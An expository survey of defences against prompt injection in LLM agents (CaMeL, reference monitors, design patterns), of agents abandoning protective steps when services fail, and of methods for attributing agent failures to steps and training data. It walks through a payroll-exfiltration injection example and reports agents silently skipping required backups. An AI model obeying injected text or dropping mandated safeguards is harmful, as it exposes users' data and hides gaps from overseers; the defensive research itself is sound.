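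Aljumaily and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which described the reference monitor, a small, trusted mechanism that authorises each action a program attempts. They argue that a developer who relies on training for security has to show that the model is unlikely to obey an attacker, which depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. A developer who uses a monitor has to show instead that the rules are right and that the code enforces them, and engineers know how to check both.

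Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this into a rule for designers. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they propose six ways to build more restricted ones.

| Pattern | Restriction | What a hostile email could still affect |
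|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does, but the assistant can't summarise email |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | The content of those actions, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that email |
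| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which conventional software then runs | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Not applicable, since this guards against instructions in the user's own prompt |

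For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning in advance, with or without code, and the dual model. They expect these patterns to limit the assistant only slightly, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on the content of a message.

### Stopping the payroll transfer

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines several of these patterns. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and a conventional program called an interpreter executes the plan. For the summary, the plan has three steps:

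1. Fetch this morning's messages.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
3. Send the summary to Dana.

The quarantined model reads the stranger's instruction in step 2 and may well try to follow it. But the model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its output as a value, not a command. No step in the plan opens the payroll file, and the user named the recipient. The file therefore stays where it is, whatever made the model comply.

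Separating the planning from the reading isn't always enough. Suppose the user says, "Send the payroll file to whoever in accounts asked for it this morning." Now the plan has to include opening the file and getting an address from the messages. The stranger's text could make the quarantined model return the outside address, and the interpreter would then send the file there while still following the plan.

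CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from and who may read it. The payroll file might be tagged "readers: finance staff" and the address "source: incoming email". Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that uses the call and its tags to decide whether to allow it. Here the policy could require every recipient to be on the reader list of everything in the message. The outside address is not on the payroll file's list, so the interpreter blocks the email. If a colleague in finance had asked for the file, the same policy would allow it to be sent.

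David C recommends a third measure, which works even without a separate planner. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If a stranger can't open the payroll file, the assistant can't either while it handles the stranger's message. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Narrow permissions also help when there is no attacker. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was using a token with unrestricted permissions.

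Newer work tries to catch bad plans earlier. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so the assistant may do a lot of work before the policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model of every path it could take, and a program checks that model against the rules before anything runs. One of their rules forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. With an equivalent rule for email, the program would reject the second payroll plan and tell the planning model which path broke the rule, so that it could try again. The program would also reject the plan if the request from accounts was genuine. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a single criterion that a computer can check by proof and that covers everything a worst-case model might do.

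### How well it works and what it costs

Aljumaily and colleagues compared these approaches on 13 invented tasks, using two open models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They ran 156 attacks on each combination of model and defence. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the smaller model first, then the larger.

| Defence | Model attempts the attacker's action | Attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
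|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Marking outside text, plus a detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Permissions specific to each task | 64% / 84% | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |

With task-specific permissions, the models attempted the attacker's actions about as often as with no defence, but seldom succeeded. The smaller model also completed more of its ordinary tasks, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model attempted even without an attacker's prompting.

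On the larger model, the detector did better than the monitor. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, so this is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adjusts to it. The monitor's result is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same list to set its permissions and to judge whether an action was authorised. A company would have to write that list itself and would make mistakes. Both models are small and old by current standards, so how often they obeyed doesn't indicate how often the newest models would.

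Other tests showed a larger loss in task completion. Aljumaily and colleagues quote figures showing that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for agents built on small models. With this defence, the agents completed only about 26% of ordinary tasks. Removing the component that vets tool calls raised this by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks through.

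Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more performance when the planner is isolated. They normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one, which an isolated planner can't do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan went unused in each run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, although some small open models improved by up to 19%. The loss came from isolating the planner alone, because the researchers left out CaMeL's data policies. A policy can specify who may receive an email, but a click has no fixed meaning, since the same click might log a user in or delete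 her data. False information on the screen can therefore still steer the agent into the wrong branch of an approved plan.

Writing the rules also takes effort, and careless rules give much less protection. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants and checked how many each type of monitor would admit. A simple list of permitted tools admitted 27. A first attempt at checking the details of each call admitted 18, and a more careful version admitted 6. Task-specific permissions admitted 1.

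Asking the user to approve each sensitive action may be an easier solution, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it is difficult over a voice interface, though tolerable on a desktop, and that tired people approve things they shouldn't. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer without a monitor missed 10% of harmful requests at first. Even if the reviewer never tired, a compromised model that kept making requests got at least one severe action approved in 93% of episodes. The figure depends on assumptions about the reviewer, but as with the stranger with 500 messages, a small chance of error on each attempt becomes a large chance of at least one error over many attempts.

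### Permitted mistakes and mistaken policies

Neither the plan nor the tags check whether the summary sent to Dana is true. The stranger's text could make the quarantined model leave out an urgent message or add a false one, and the interpreter would send the result as planned. In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, all 14 attacks that got past the task-specific permissions were of this kind. The task was to write a report on the pressure in an industrial system, which the agent had permission to do, and the attacker wanted the report to be false. Stricter checks on the tool call wouldn't have helped, because the call was legitimate.

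The lost budget is a harder case for this view because there was no attacker. The assistant had permission to delete files in that folder, and tracking where the note came from would probably not have flagged a problem. Most defenses against prompt injection don't apply here, though the general advice to limit damage, for example with backups, still does.

Policies can be wrong too. If an administrator has left the payroll file readable by anyone with a link, the interpreter will let the stranger read it. To estimate how much missing rules matter, Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model that tried every attack in their collection. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average harm was 0.69 when every rule was in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being in place, and 5.32 when that chance was 40%.

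### When the protection itself fails

A company might require the assistant to scan every attachment before sending it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a service like the scanner stops working. It tested seven models on 12 types of task that each required a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it. Of the 756 runs, some had every service working, some had faults injected at random and some had faults aimed at the protective service.

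When the faults hit the protective service, agents dropped the protection and carried on in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so anyone who checked only the result would have missed the dropped protection. Nobody had told the agents to skip the protection. They were looking for another way to finish the task, which is normally what a user wants from an agent.

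Many agents ignored the protective step even when every service was working, and 84 of 251 such runs involved an unprotected action. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped its protection after a fault, but in 25 of 36 runs with targeted faults it had worked without protection from the start.

Giving the agents better information did not reliably help. In a second set of experiments, they could check a signed record of whether the protective step had succeeded. In 68 runs, they received a genuine answer that it had not, but still planned the unprotected action.

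Ma and colleagues then moved the requirement out of the agent's instructions and into a gate that every sensitive action had to pass. They ran 864 further tests on four models. There were 97 unprotected actions in the runs without the gate and none in the 576 runs planned with it, as expected if the gate works and cannot be bypassed. The number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative. When the protective service failed and the gate only refused the action, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the gate also explained another way to meet the requirement, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

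Even a sound gate can rely on an outdated authorisation. In scripted tests where someone withdrew or changed an authorisation after the agent made its plan, the original gate stopped none of 112 actions. A version that rechecked the authorisation just before each action stopped all 112.

### Whether engineers can do without a diagnosis

Critics accept that limits on an agent reduce damage, but they doubt that engineers can set the right limits without understanding the model. Suppose the company responds to the payroll attack by blocking email to outside addresses. A month later, the assistant follows instructions in a calendar invitation and deletes messages. The same weakness may have caused both failures, but the company blocked only the route by which the first one did harm. If its engineers had known why the model complied the first time, they might have foreseen the second failure.

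Choosing permissions raises a similar problem. An email assistant that can't send email is of little use, so the company has to decide, for example, whether to let it answer customers without supervision. That depends on how often it would write something false or harmful, and in what circumstances, which are facts about the model. The results from Aljumaily and colleagues support the critics here. The same monitor determined which attacks could succeed with either model, but 2 of 156 succeeded with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one.

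There is also evidence that some versions of these controls protect very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two of them, one modelled on CaMeL and the other on Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls. Neither reduced successful attacks by a distinguishable amount, and the Progent version cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Of the defences added in that test, only a model trained to resist injected instructions brought a measurable improvement. But the CaMeL version was a gate on commands without CaMeL's separate planner, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to these adaptations. The result is a reason not to assume that adding a simplified gate to an existing agent protects it as well as the full design would.

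Defenders of the approach reply that a rule about actions generalises better than a diagnosis. The rule that only finance staff may receive the payroll file covers every wording of the stranger's message, calendar invitations, and attacks nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on why the model obeyed. The engineers could have found the risk of deleted messages by going through the assistant's tools and asking what an attacker could do with each. They wrote that short list of tools themselves, whereas nobody can list every input that might make a model misbehave. They can use the same test to decide which permissions to grant, choosing only those they could tolerate an attacker having.

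This answer is convincing for the payroll file, where a company can say in advance what must never happen. It works less well for replies to customers. An attacker who controlled those replies could write anything in the company's name, so a strict reading of the test would forbid unsupervised replies. A company that wants them anyway has to rely on how the model usually behaves. It therefore needs measured failure rates, with their statistical limits, and whatever engineers can learn about the causes of failures.

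The two kinds of work can also support each other. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures can reveal the attack. The log also helps with diagnosis. If an agent tries to send the payroll file and is refused, investigators can study the trajectory while the file is still safe. The trajectory shows which action would have done the harm, although the agent may have gone wrong many steps earlier.

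## Can the step where an agent went wrong be located?

A developer with the record of a failed run usually wants to know which step to fix. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that step and, where several agents work together, the agent that took it. People who trust debugging expect most failed runs to contain such a step, but others doubt that failures have single causes and expect many runs to contain several candidates or none. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well language models perform this task, mostly by comparing the models' answers with human labels. They have seldom corrected the labelled step and rerun the agent.

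### What the definition assumes

The usual target is the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Write τ for the failed trajectory, and τ(t) for the run that results when someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the agents carry on. Then

decisive step = min { t : τ fails and τ(t) succeeds }

In the lost budget case, the decisive step is step 3, the deletion. Deleting budget_v1 instead would have saved the budget. Steps 1 and 2, which list the folder and open the note, contain no obvious mistake, and correcting the closing message at step 4 would be too late.

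A decisive error can be located only if correcting a single step would make the run succeed. If a run contains two errors that each spoil the result, it will still fail after either one is corrected, so neither is decisive.

The investigator also has to know what the correct action would have been. At step 3, the assistant could have deleted the other file, checked the dates or asked the user. An investigator who thinks a careful assistant would have requested the file dates when it listed the folder would call step 1 an error. If the dates would have prevented the deletion, step 1 would also be the decisive step, because it came earlier. Another investigator could agree about everything that happened but still choose step 3, because they disagree about what a competent assistant would do at step 1.

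Finally, the definition treats the outcome as fixed. The assistant deletes the wrong file in only 12% of runs, so one successful rerun after a correction is hardly evidence that the correction mattered. A version that allows for chance compares success rates with and without the correction, like the reruns with and without the note:

gain(t) = P(success | restart at t with a correction) − P(success | restart at t without one)

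For the deletion, the gain is at most 12 percentage points. Every step now has a gain, so someone has to decide how large a gain makes a step decisive.

### Language models as judges

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, started most of the work on automating this task. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), it contains 184 failed runs on research questions. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled and have a median length of 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer and other agents, and have a median length of about 32 steps. Human annotators labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

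The benchmark came with three procedures for using a language model as the judge.

- Whole log: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides at each step whether this is the decisive error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A log of 32 steps takes five decisions.

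*AgenTracer* found that the strongest reasoning models of its time were generally less than 10% accurate. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three procedures on all 184 logs with newer models and compared them with its own method, DeFA, which first maps how the steps depend on one another. These are the results with GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| Procedure | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
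|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA identifies the exact step almost three times as often as a judge that reads the whole log, but the two come within three steps about equally often. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, reading the whole log scored higher on the within-three-steps measure, at 72.8% against 69.0%. That measure is lenient, since a guess in the middle of a 10-step log is close enough for seven of the ten possible answers. Still, much of DeFA's improvement seems to come from choosing among neighbouring steps, where the label itself is easiest to dispute.

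Using a stronger model is not enough to locate the step reliably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several stronger models on a held-out part of Who&When. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the labelled step in 51% of the shorter logs and 36% of the longer ones. It named the right agent in 82% of the longer logs, but naming the agent is easier because one agent often takes many of the steps.

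### How far the labels can be trusted

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much experts agree on which steps caused a failure. Three hired experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently reviewed the same 289 failed runs. They marked every step that helped cause the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Longer logs took about half an hour each. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

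In and colleagues conclude that language models seemed bad at attribution because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. They asked each model three times to name the failing steps, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. They scored the match from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top of the ranking. On logs from the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter logs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

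Models evidently do much better than chance at predicting what experts will mark. But the ranking score gives partial credit, unlike exact matching, so we can't tell from it how much of the earlier failure was due to the labels. The experts also had a broader task than the one in Who&When, which was to pick the decisive step. They may have agreed on the worst error in a run while differing over the minor ones.

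Wang and colleagues compared the Who&When labels with the judgments of an instance of Claude, which read each of 88 runs in full, without seeing the label, and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. It chose the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices need not contradict the labels, since an early wrong assumption in a plan may do no harm until a later step acts on it. The later choices do contradict the labels. In most of those 11 runs, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different fault led to the failure. If that reading is right, correcting the labelled step would not have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues checked these cases by hand, but they did not measure how well Claude's other records agree with a human reader's.

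They also found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run, which a text search can confirm. In 25 of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels for 21 of those 25 runs attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the web surfer. Such a label could still be correct if the web surfer's mistake led to the text that triggered the filter, but the run might equally have crashed with that mistake corrected. A judge that learns to reproduce these labels will learn to attribute failures to agents in runs that the surrounding software ended.

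Other researchers have changed what annotators record. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started from 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and excluded 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. In the remaining 88, annotators labelled the steps that contributed to the failure and did not have to choose just one. Locating these steps also depends on what the records of a run include. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks show only what the agents wrote, not the inputs and context that a developer would consult when debugging.

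### Following an error from step to step

A wrong answer often passes through several steps before anyone sees it, and in hindsight all of those steps look wrong. DeFA tries to separate the source of the error from the steps that repeated it.

1. A program links requests to their results and delegated tasks to the steps that carried them out. A language model adds a link wherever a later step used something from an earlier one, such as a retrieved figure.
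2. The model flags every step that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces each flagged step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and notes whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the problem.
4. A final query to the model compares the candidates. For each one, the model judges whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether taking it would have led to success.

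DeFA divides a long log into segments and gives the model the full text of one segment with summaries of the others.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about how many films appear in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the web surfer retrieves a table with the domestic ranking. At step 16, an assistant compares the two rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the table, and includes the film just below it. It therefore counts five shared films instead of six, and the system gives five as its answer at step 19. DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19.

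Step 12 is ruled out because the table was correct. Steps 16 and 19 are both candidates, since changing the answer from five to six at step 19 would also have turned the failure into a success. Step 16 is decisive only because it came earlier, and both DeFA and the human annotator chose it. DeFA breaks such ties slightly differently from the definition, by comparing how directly each step explains the failure and how strong the evidence is. Both rules select step 16 here, but in other cases DeFA could choose a later step because its error is more obvious.

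If the assistant had also dropped another shared film at step 14 while copying the other ranking, either step alone would have been enough to cause the failure.

| Steps corrected | Shared films counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Wrong |
| 14 only | 5 | Wrong |
| 16 only | 5 | Wrong |
| 14 and 16 | 6 | Right |

Correcting step 14 or step 16 alone leaves the answer wrong, so the accurate diagnosis names both steps. Changing the answer to six at step 19 would make the run succeed, so step 19 is the decisive step under a literal reading of the definition, even though it only reported the count. If only steps that introduced an error can qualify, the run has no decisive step. Annotators for a benchmark that requires one label would still have to choose a step. They would choose step 14 if they looked for the earliest error and step 16 if they looked for the error closest to the answer.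 A method like DeFA also has to return one step, so its score would depend on which rule the annotator followed.

Cases where either of two faults would have caused the failure by itself, like redundant components in a network, may be fairly common. In 34 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded another, causally independent fault that also reached the failure, although in 8 of those 34 it was a crash of the surrounding software. Nobody reran these trajectories, so it isn't known how often each fault would have been enough by itself. Searching for pairs also takes much more work, since a run of 30 steps has 435 possible pairs of corrections, compared with 30 single ones.

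The judgment in DeFA's last stage is a prediction, because no agent continues from the corrected step. Some evidence of DeFA's practical value does not depend on the labels. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for later ones. Agents were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate on new tasks than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. The comparison covers the whole diagnosis, including its explanation, so the benefit may not come from naming the right step.

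### Finding the evidence in very long logs

Most Who&When logs fit easily into a model's input, but the records of recent agents often don't. The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had to cover more than 70,000 messages and files. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that each pass through the record found evidence that earlier ones had missed. They argue that judges fail on long logs because they settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough.

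Their remedy, Continual Search, lets the judge open files as it needs them and give an answer, then tells it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not examined. A control condition only asks the judge to reconsider. In the test, the judge had to classify the first consequential error in each of 50 failed runs, whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found, rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the search instructions and to 0.479 with the control. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 in both conditions, so simply asking it to reconsider worked just as well.

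The extra rounds did not help on the shorter Who&When logs (median length 2,400 tokens). The judge had already read nearly everything, and pressure to reconsider often led it to change its answer to an incorrect one. Repeated questioning therefore seems worthwhile only while the judge has material left to read, which an auditor can check by recording which files it has opened.

### Locating the step without step labels

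Labels marking the faulty step are slow to produce and, as the experts' disagreements suggest, partly a matter of opinion. Runs known to have failed are much easier to collect. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use such runs without any record of where they went wrong.

Their method, SOAP, feeds the steps to a small open model and records the activations for each one. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the method looks for the main patterns of variation across all the steps, and gives a high error score to a step that matches a chosen band of these patterns poorly. The trouble is that the steps after an error can look stranger than the error itself. An agent that clicks the wrong link may spend the next ten steps on failed attempts to recover. SOAP therefore passes part of each score back to the earlier steps on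 which the later one drew:

new score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

The weights come from the model's attention, which shows how strongly the model draws on each earlier step when processing a later one. Suppose steps 12, 16 and 19 in the film example have scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.4. Without the adjustment, the method would choose step 19. If step 19 draws mainly on step 16 and γ is 0.5, step 16 gains half of 2.4 and rises to 3.2. Step 12 rises to about 2.0, and step 19 stays at 2.4 because nothing follows it.

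With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of test logs from the shorter part of Who&When and 34.5% from the longer part. The best alternative with the same model, ErrorProbe, reached 39.7% and 21.8%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, including γ and the band of patterns, so the method is not completely free of labels. Attention is also only a rough guide to dependence, because a model can attend to a step without using its content.

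Another way to score an action is to compare the probability a model gives it after reinforcement learning with the probability the model gave it before, as in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026). If training made the action much less likely, the action was probably a poor one. The paper proves that under ideal training, the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one is proportional to how much better the action is than the trained model's average action in that situation. On Who&When, the score's step accuracy is close to that of a method trained for the task. Computing the score requires both versions of the model, which outsiders have only for some open models.

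### What judges represent and what they answer

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that name the wrong step still contain information about the right one. They ran the logs through seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, on part of the data to separate the labelled steps from the others. In each held-out log, they took the step with the highest sum as the probe's prediction.

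With Qwen 7B, the largest of these models, the best of three prompting methods found the labelled step in 14% of the shorter logs, while the probe found it in 48%. In the longer logs, the figures were 7% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the information the models encode and the answers they output.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. The probe may have picked up the annotators' habits, such as a tendency to blame a certain agent or stage of the run. Training the same kind of probe on only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the result such habits explain.

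A further experiment, grafting, provides somewhat better evidence. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads that tend to focus on the labelled step and other heads that determine the model's answer. They then passed the first group's choice of step to the second, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the shorter logs to 30%. Grafting needs labels only to select the heads. The target is still the human label, so if a label marks a step that the agents later repaired, a better probe is more likely to repeat that mistake.

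### Planting the error

A researcher who inserts an error into a run knows where it is. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed trajectories made this way. For each one, researchers took a successful run, replayed it exactly up to a chosen step, inserted one error and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. The inserted errors fall into 18 types, including mistakes in perception, planning and verification.

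These labels are better evidence of causation than an annotator's opinion, because someone changed the step and the outcome changed too. Some may still be wrong when outcomes vary by chance. For example, researchers might insert 1,000 errors, of which 500 always cause a failure and 500 are harmless. If the agents fail 12% of the time anyway, about 60 of the runs with harmless errors will also fail, so 60 of the 560 retained runs, or 11%, would have a false label. The researchers can detect this by repeating each continuation with and without the error.

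Judges do well on this benchmark. On 300 of its text trajectories, Deng and colleagues found the exact step where the agent went wrong 69.7% of the time by having GLM-5.2 read the whole log, and 80.3% of the time with DeFA. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

The planted cases are also simple. Raj and colleagues note that the trajectories average only 7.5 steps. Each contains one error inserted into a run that had been going well, so the assumption of a single decisive step is built in. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, because they follow from its earlier reasoning and fit with its later steps. High scores on planted errors show that judges can find an isolated fault, but they are little evidence of how often natural failures have one.

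### Correcting the step and running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from an accompanying symptom by reading a finished transcript. To test an explanation, they want researchers to restore the agent and its environment to the moment in question, change only what the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. If researchers don't do this, the method that produced the explanation should already have passed a test against cases verified this way.

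Several tools already rerun trajectories. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes from there. Causal Agent Replay keeps the earlier actions fixed, changes one step and repeats the rest to estimate a distribution of outcomes, though its developer has validated it only on two artificial systems. REFLECT inserts a message that points out the error. It also tries a message with no useful content and a repair at the wrong step. These comparisons are useful because any interruption might make an agent more careful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published measurements of how closely any of these tools' restored runs match the originals.

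A small experiment shows why a replay should be checked against the original run. It used 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so anyone who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%, because the snapshots had not stored the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the software saved that position, all 24 states matched. The experiment used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the final result was the same in every case, so it does not show that such mismatches distort real attributions.

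Restoring the environment is as important as restoring the text. Suppose an investigator edits the lost budget's trajectory so that the agent deletes budget_v1. If budget_v2 is still missing from the folder, the agent will continue from a situation that could never have arisen. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive bug fixes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work. An investigator who corrects an agent's memory but leaves its damaged files in place would miss effects like this.

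A rerun study of several hundred natural failures could settle how often a decisive step exists. For each failure, researchers would restore the state before every step that may have introduced an error, check that unedited restorations behave like the original run, and then continue many times with and without a correction. Where no single correction helped, they would correct pairs of steps. Fifty reruns with the correction and fifty without would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points, but failures that are rare under the same conditions, like the wrong deletion, would need more. If one correction rescued most runs and corrections at other steps did much less, engineers would be justified in looking for a decisive step, and judges could be scored against a verified answer. If most runs needed two or more corrections, or recovered equally well after corrections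 at many different steps, there would usually be no single step to find.

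## Can a behaviour be traced back to training?

Finding the faulty step does not explain why the model tends to take it. In the budget case, the developer may have rewarded the assistant for finishing tasks without bothering users, or trained it on many documents in which notes are reliable. Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more likely. Its methods range from retraining the model to searching the data for suspicious words, and the methods that need less computation can miss a cause that does not resemble the behaviour.

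### Retraining without the suspect data

The best test is to train the model again without the suspect data, keep everything else the same and compare the failure rates, as in the reruns with and without the note. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of removing an example the gold standard, but measuring it for every example takes one training run per example. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often uses thousands of examples, so it would need thousands of extra runs. Pre-training a large model is usually too expensive for developers to repeat, and outside investigators seldom have the data.

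Two models trained on the same data in different random orders will fail at somewhat different rates, so a fair comparison needs several training runs on each side.

Because the test is so expensive, people often rely on weaker evidence and treat it as equivalent. They confuse three findings:

1. The dataset contains the behaviour. A search turns up examples of it, as a search of any very large body of text usually will.
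2. Training increased the behaviour. The model does it more often after some stage of training than before, which identifies the stage but not the ingredient.
3. Removing the data removes the behaviour. Only this finding shows that the model would not have behaved this way without the data.

The first can hold without the third. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested this by retraining language models small enough to train repeatedly. One test removed every Wikipedia sentence that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many sentences that named only one. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the remaining knowledge may come from indirect evidence, and the filtering also made some questions easier by weakening the wrong options. The result was clearer for grammar, where one test checked whether models preferred "I'm not playing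 anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". Removing the sentences that showed this pattern cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. In the form used by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the influence of an example z on a behaviour f is

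influence = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

Here f could be the log-probability of deleting budget_v2, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the example. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move, and so how steeply that loss rises as they move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient of the example's loss by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the example would move the weights.

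Take a model with only two weights. The gradient of f is (2, 1), the gradient of the loss on z is (−1, −1), and the data holds the first weight with a stiffness of 10 and the second with 0.5. The influence is

−(2 × −1/10 + 1 × −1/0.5) = 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2

The first weight matters more to the behaviour, but the second contributes nearly all the influence because little else constrains it. The score is positive, so giving the example more weight should make the behaviour more likely. Deleting the example from a dataset of N examples should change f by about −2.2/N.

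The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training before that point, that the loss is often not bowl-shaped, and that the standard corrections change what the formula estimates.

The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a model with a billion weights, it would have 10¹⁸ entries. The crudest approximation ignores the Hessian and compares gradients directly, while K-FAC keeps a compressed version of it for each layer. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refinement of K-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. When they read the highest-ranked examples, they found that the scores seemed to depend more on surface features than on meaning.

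Sindlinger and colleagues got mixed results when they had each method rank training sentences by how much more each one favoured a correct test sentence than an incorrect one. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction that the model had learned from. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the methods reached at most 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the methods reached at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive.

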